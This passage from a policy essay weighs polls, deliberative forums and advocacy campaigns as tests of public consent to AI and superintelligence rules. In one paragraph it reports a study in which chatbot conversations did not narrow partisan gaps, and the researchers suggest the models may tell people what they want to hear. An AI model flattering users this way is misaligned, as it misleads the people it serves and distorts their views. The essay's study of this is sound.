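The supporting argument came first in 12 of the 13 pairs. That could have favoured regulation, although the opposing argument came last for all four of the domestic proposals that came with arguments. Randomising the order for each respondent would remove this possible bias.

The two sides' arguments also differed in how concrete they were. Supporters of testing could point to a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes, while opponents mostly offered general points about markets and bureaucracy. This may reflect the evidence each side has, but people tend to remember stories longer than principles. One argument for testing was that companies purposely harm their customers, and that health insurers designed AI programs to reject as many claims as possible. The questionnaire gives no source for this, and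 insurers would surely dispute the intent. The argument doesn't meet the accuracy condition, yet 82 percent found it convincing.

The sample came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9 percent. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability samples also show majority support for more regulation.

Support looks stable, since every proposal stayed above 70 percent in every survey that reported it. But the comparison is weakened by differences between the surveys. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) surveyed registered voters in 2024 and all adults in later surveys. PPC's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) says the 2026 survey asked only about proposals that had already won support from both parties. It mentions briefings and arguments only for the earlier surveys. If respondents in 2026 answered without them, the similar results would suggest that support doesn't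 depend on PPC's briefing, but also that hearing the arguments changed few minds.

Whether a result is stable also depends on the threshold. Support for tests before use would have cleared a two-thirds threshold in all three years. At 80 percent, it would have passed in 2024 and failed in 2025 and 2026, although it had barely changed.

The survey's biggest limitation as a buy-in test is that none of its six proposals is about superintelligence. The 2025 briefing does mention experts who fear that humans could lose control of highly capable AI, and says it will return to long-term concerns. PPC's other surveys came a little closer. The Fulcrum reports that voters in 2024 supported an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects, and in 2026, 77 percent of adults favoured a treaty on large-scale AI. Neither result shows whether people would accept superintelligence.

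### Deliberation

PPC's respondents read arguments individually. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give people vetted briefings, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that participants in every country became more positive about AI.

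| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used ChatGPT or similar: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |

These figures are changes among the participants and aren't measured against the control groups. Many people also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so some of the new optimism may have come from using the product rather than from the discussion. As optimism grew, so did agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data, which rose by more than 11 points in the United States and Spain.

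A Norwegian deliberative poll moved opinion in the same direction. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues recruited 207 residents to discuss the use of AI in placing refugees, helping unemployed people into work and deciding on parole. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports that participants were more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses. This challenges any advocate who assumes that informed people will turn against AI. It is only weak evidence about superintelligence, though, because people can learn how software might help a parole officer without learning whether humans could control a far more capable system.

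Such changes need not be manufactured. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging other kinds of influence. Its rationale, which is close to the swap rule, is that people can agree that a process is fair without agreeing on which way opinion should move.

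Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether chatbots, a far cheaper method, could produce similar changes. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models, and most of the participants discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered. Opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in those polls. Deliberation had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear. A buy-in test that relied on AI companies' chatbots would fail the independence condition anyway.

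A citizens' assembly is smaller and usually produces recommendations rather than percentages. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered a survey, 177 of them volunteered for all four days, and 40 took part. They wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans.

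The organisers found that people on the political right made up 11.2 percent of survey respondents but only 6.8 percent of volunteers, and the final selection raised their share to 8.1 percent. Even without this underrepresentation, a vote among 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points. An assembly of this size can work out what conditions people would want, but it can't establish that a country has agreed to them.

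### Four cases

*Hands*, an advertisement by the safety group FLI, shows a carpenter and a farmer. It makes almost no factual claims and doesn't pretend to come from a citizens' movement. It passes the standard if the advertisement itself names FLI and FLI's main donor. An industry advertisement with the same pictures and a slogan about American greatness would pass on the same terms. The standard doesn't require advertisements to be informative, which is one reason the measurement has to supply the arguments.

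If a TikTok creator accepts Build American AI's $5,000, follows its script about losing the technology race and doesn't mention the payment, the video fails on disclosure and on false grassroots. It also fails on accuracy if it presents the forecast as fact. The same judgment applies to a teacher who takes FLI's money and reads out FLI's words without telling viewers.

FLI sponsored its superintelligence poll, so the poll fails the independence condition however good its questions are. It only partly meets the conditions on wording and arguments, because the question order is unclear and respondents saw a list of benefits but not a case that supporters of superintelligence had written or approved. It also can't show that opinions are stable, because there was only one round of interviews. The poll is still useful evidence, even though it doesn't meet the standard.

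The other side has polls too, so the swap is easy to try. The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America’s Future* comes from a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, an early supporter of Leading the Future. It asked likely voters whether it should be easier or more difficult for companies to develop AI that helps researchers find cures for rare diseases. Hardly anyone wants to make finding cures more difficult. An advocate could get the opposite result by asking about AI that helps terrorists find weapons. Anyone who rejects the Cicero poll because of its sponsor has to reject FLI's as a buy-in test for the same reason.

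PPC and its partners don't advocate policies or endorse candidates, and for the Maryland survey PPC published its wording and let respondents hear both sides. The survey will qualify as a measurement of support for most of its own proposals once PPC corrects the argument about insurers and shuffles the order. It still won't qualify for audits, because respondents saw no arguments specifically about them.

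| Condition | FLI's *Hands* | Undisclosed pro-AI video | FLI's poll | Maryland survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Pass if labelled | Fail | – | – |
| Accuracy | Pass | Fail if the forecast is stated as fact | – | – |
| No false grassroots | Pass | Fail | – | – |
| Independence | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| Published wording | – | – | Partly | Pass |
| Both sides' best arguments | – | – | Partly | Mostly |
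| Stability | – | – | Not tested | Pass at two-thirds |
| **Verdict** | **Acceptable if labelled** | **Unacceptable** | **Evidence, but not a buy-in test** | **Sound model, wrong subject for a buy-in test** |

### Objections

#### Disclosure doesn't equalise money

A company that labels every advertisement can still run ten times as many as its opponents. The measurement conditions correct for part of this imbalance, because everyone in a survey like PPC's reads about as many arguments from one side as from the other. But months of advertising may already have shaped people's views, and 20 minutes of reading won't fully undo that.

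Officials could also treat results close to the threshold as undecided. On the most generous assumptions, a $100 million national campaign would move opinion by 8 points, so one such campaign could account for any result within 8 points of the threshold. This buffer is demanding, since with a two-thirds threshold it would leave PPC's 2025 results on training data and autonomous weapons undecided, although 74 percent supported both. Both sides would have to accept the buffer before they knew which side it would help.

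#### Organisers can bias deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process is free of bias, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings. Organisers also choose the question. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, with 503 people in the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and civil society groups vetted the briefings. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards such as the user's final approval.

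Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same caution, so in this case a sponsor with a stake in the outcome didn't hide an inconvenient result. But the forum's two guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither prompts people to say that companies shouldn't build agents at all. A forum that asked only where people see the most danger would be equally slanted. By comparison, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the contents of an actual law, Colorado's AI act. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and a control group of 273.

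University organisers have interests too. An AI research centre hosted the Swiss assembly, which called for long-term research funding. The members may well have wanted this whoever the host was, but the host should not be the only judge of that.

It would be fairer to let each side nominate an organiser and have the two run separate deliberations on the same question. With 500 people in each, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the organisers had influenced the result, and neither deliberation should count until somebody explained the gap.

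*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* acknowledges that many people who didn't take part may not feel represented if the participants change their minds. One reply it gives is that the results show what the whole public would think under good conditions. Such results are a reasonable source of advice, but they don't amount to consent. A patient hasn't agreed to an operation just because 500 well-informed patients would agree to it. For a buy-in test, officials could publish what the participants concluded and why, then ask everyone else whether they agree.

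#### Equal time can misrepresent experts

If nearly all experts agree on a fact, giving each side equal time makes them look divided. Leaving out the numbers can also mislead people. PPC told respondents that some AI experts fear uncontrollable systems and that others think the concern is exaggerated, so respondents couldn't tell whether the worried group was a fringe or half the field.

Organisers can avoid this by separating facts from choices. A briefing should report the spread of expert opinion, using surveys such as AI Impacts', and include the surveys' response rates and differences in wording. Supporters and opponents should then get equal time to argue about what to do. Xiyue (2026) similarly argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at judging values and how much risk to accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure.

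The two sides will also disagree about who is an expert. The average estimate of the danger would probably be higher among people who work on AI safety than among everyone who has published on machine learning. The organisers should choose a definition before they see the answers, or report the results for both groups.

#### The standard may be too demanding

No survey or deliberation described here meets all four measurement conditions for superintelligence. But PPC has asked about some of the same AI rules three times in two years, with respondents from ordinary commercial panels, so the standard is within reach. Somebody would have to write a briefing on superintelligence, get each camp to approve its own arguments and repeat the survey. Stability is the condition a result is most likely to stop meeting over time. Hewitt and colleagues warn that deliberative results can become outdated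 quickly on a subject that changes as fast as AI, so a qualifying result should have an expiry date.

A more serious worry is that someone will deliberately make the standard impossible to meet. Each added condition helps opponents of superintelligence if a ban stays in force until a measurement qualifies, but helps companies if they may build in the meantime. The swap rule therefore has to cover the default as well. Anyone who insists on a condition should be willing to do so even if failing to meet it would give their opponents what they want.

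### When no measurement qualifies

The swap rule can't choose the default by itself, because somebody has to weigh the harm of a needless ban against the harm of a disastrous launch. But it does rule out keeping the ban because of industry manipulation while treating manipulation by advocates as irrelevant, or the reverse.

The default should stay the same whichever side spoiled the measurement. Deciding against the side at fault would reward people for posing as their opponents, as the "John Doomer" account allegedly did.

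Officials also need to set the standard in advance. Xiyue suggests that assemblies could agree on the limits of emergency powers before an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within them. Similarly, an assembly could recommend, before either campaign starts, what should happen if the test fails and for how long. A legislature would then have to adopt the recommendation, since an assembly of 40 or even 500 people has no authority to bind a country.

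If the deciding concern is that a disastrous launch can't be reversed, the sensible default is a temporary hold. The hold should have a fixed end, perhaps two years away, and a public body should be funded and required to repeat the measurement before then, so that nobody can prolong the hold by refusing to measure again. If the second attempt also failed, the legislature would have to vote openly on whether to renew the hold. People who think delay causes more deaths than it prevents will prefer to allow building until a qualifying measurement shows that the public objects, but they should accept the same deadline and the same duty to repeat the measurement.
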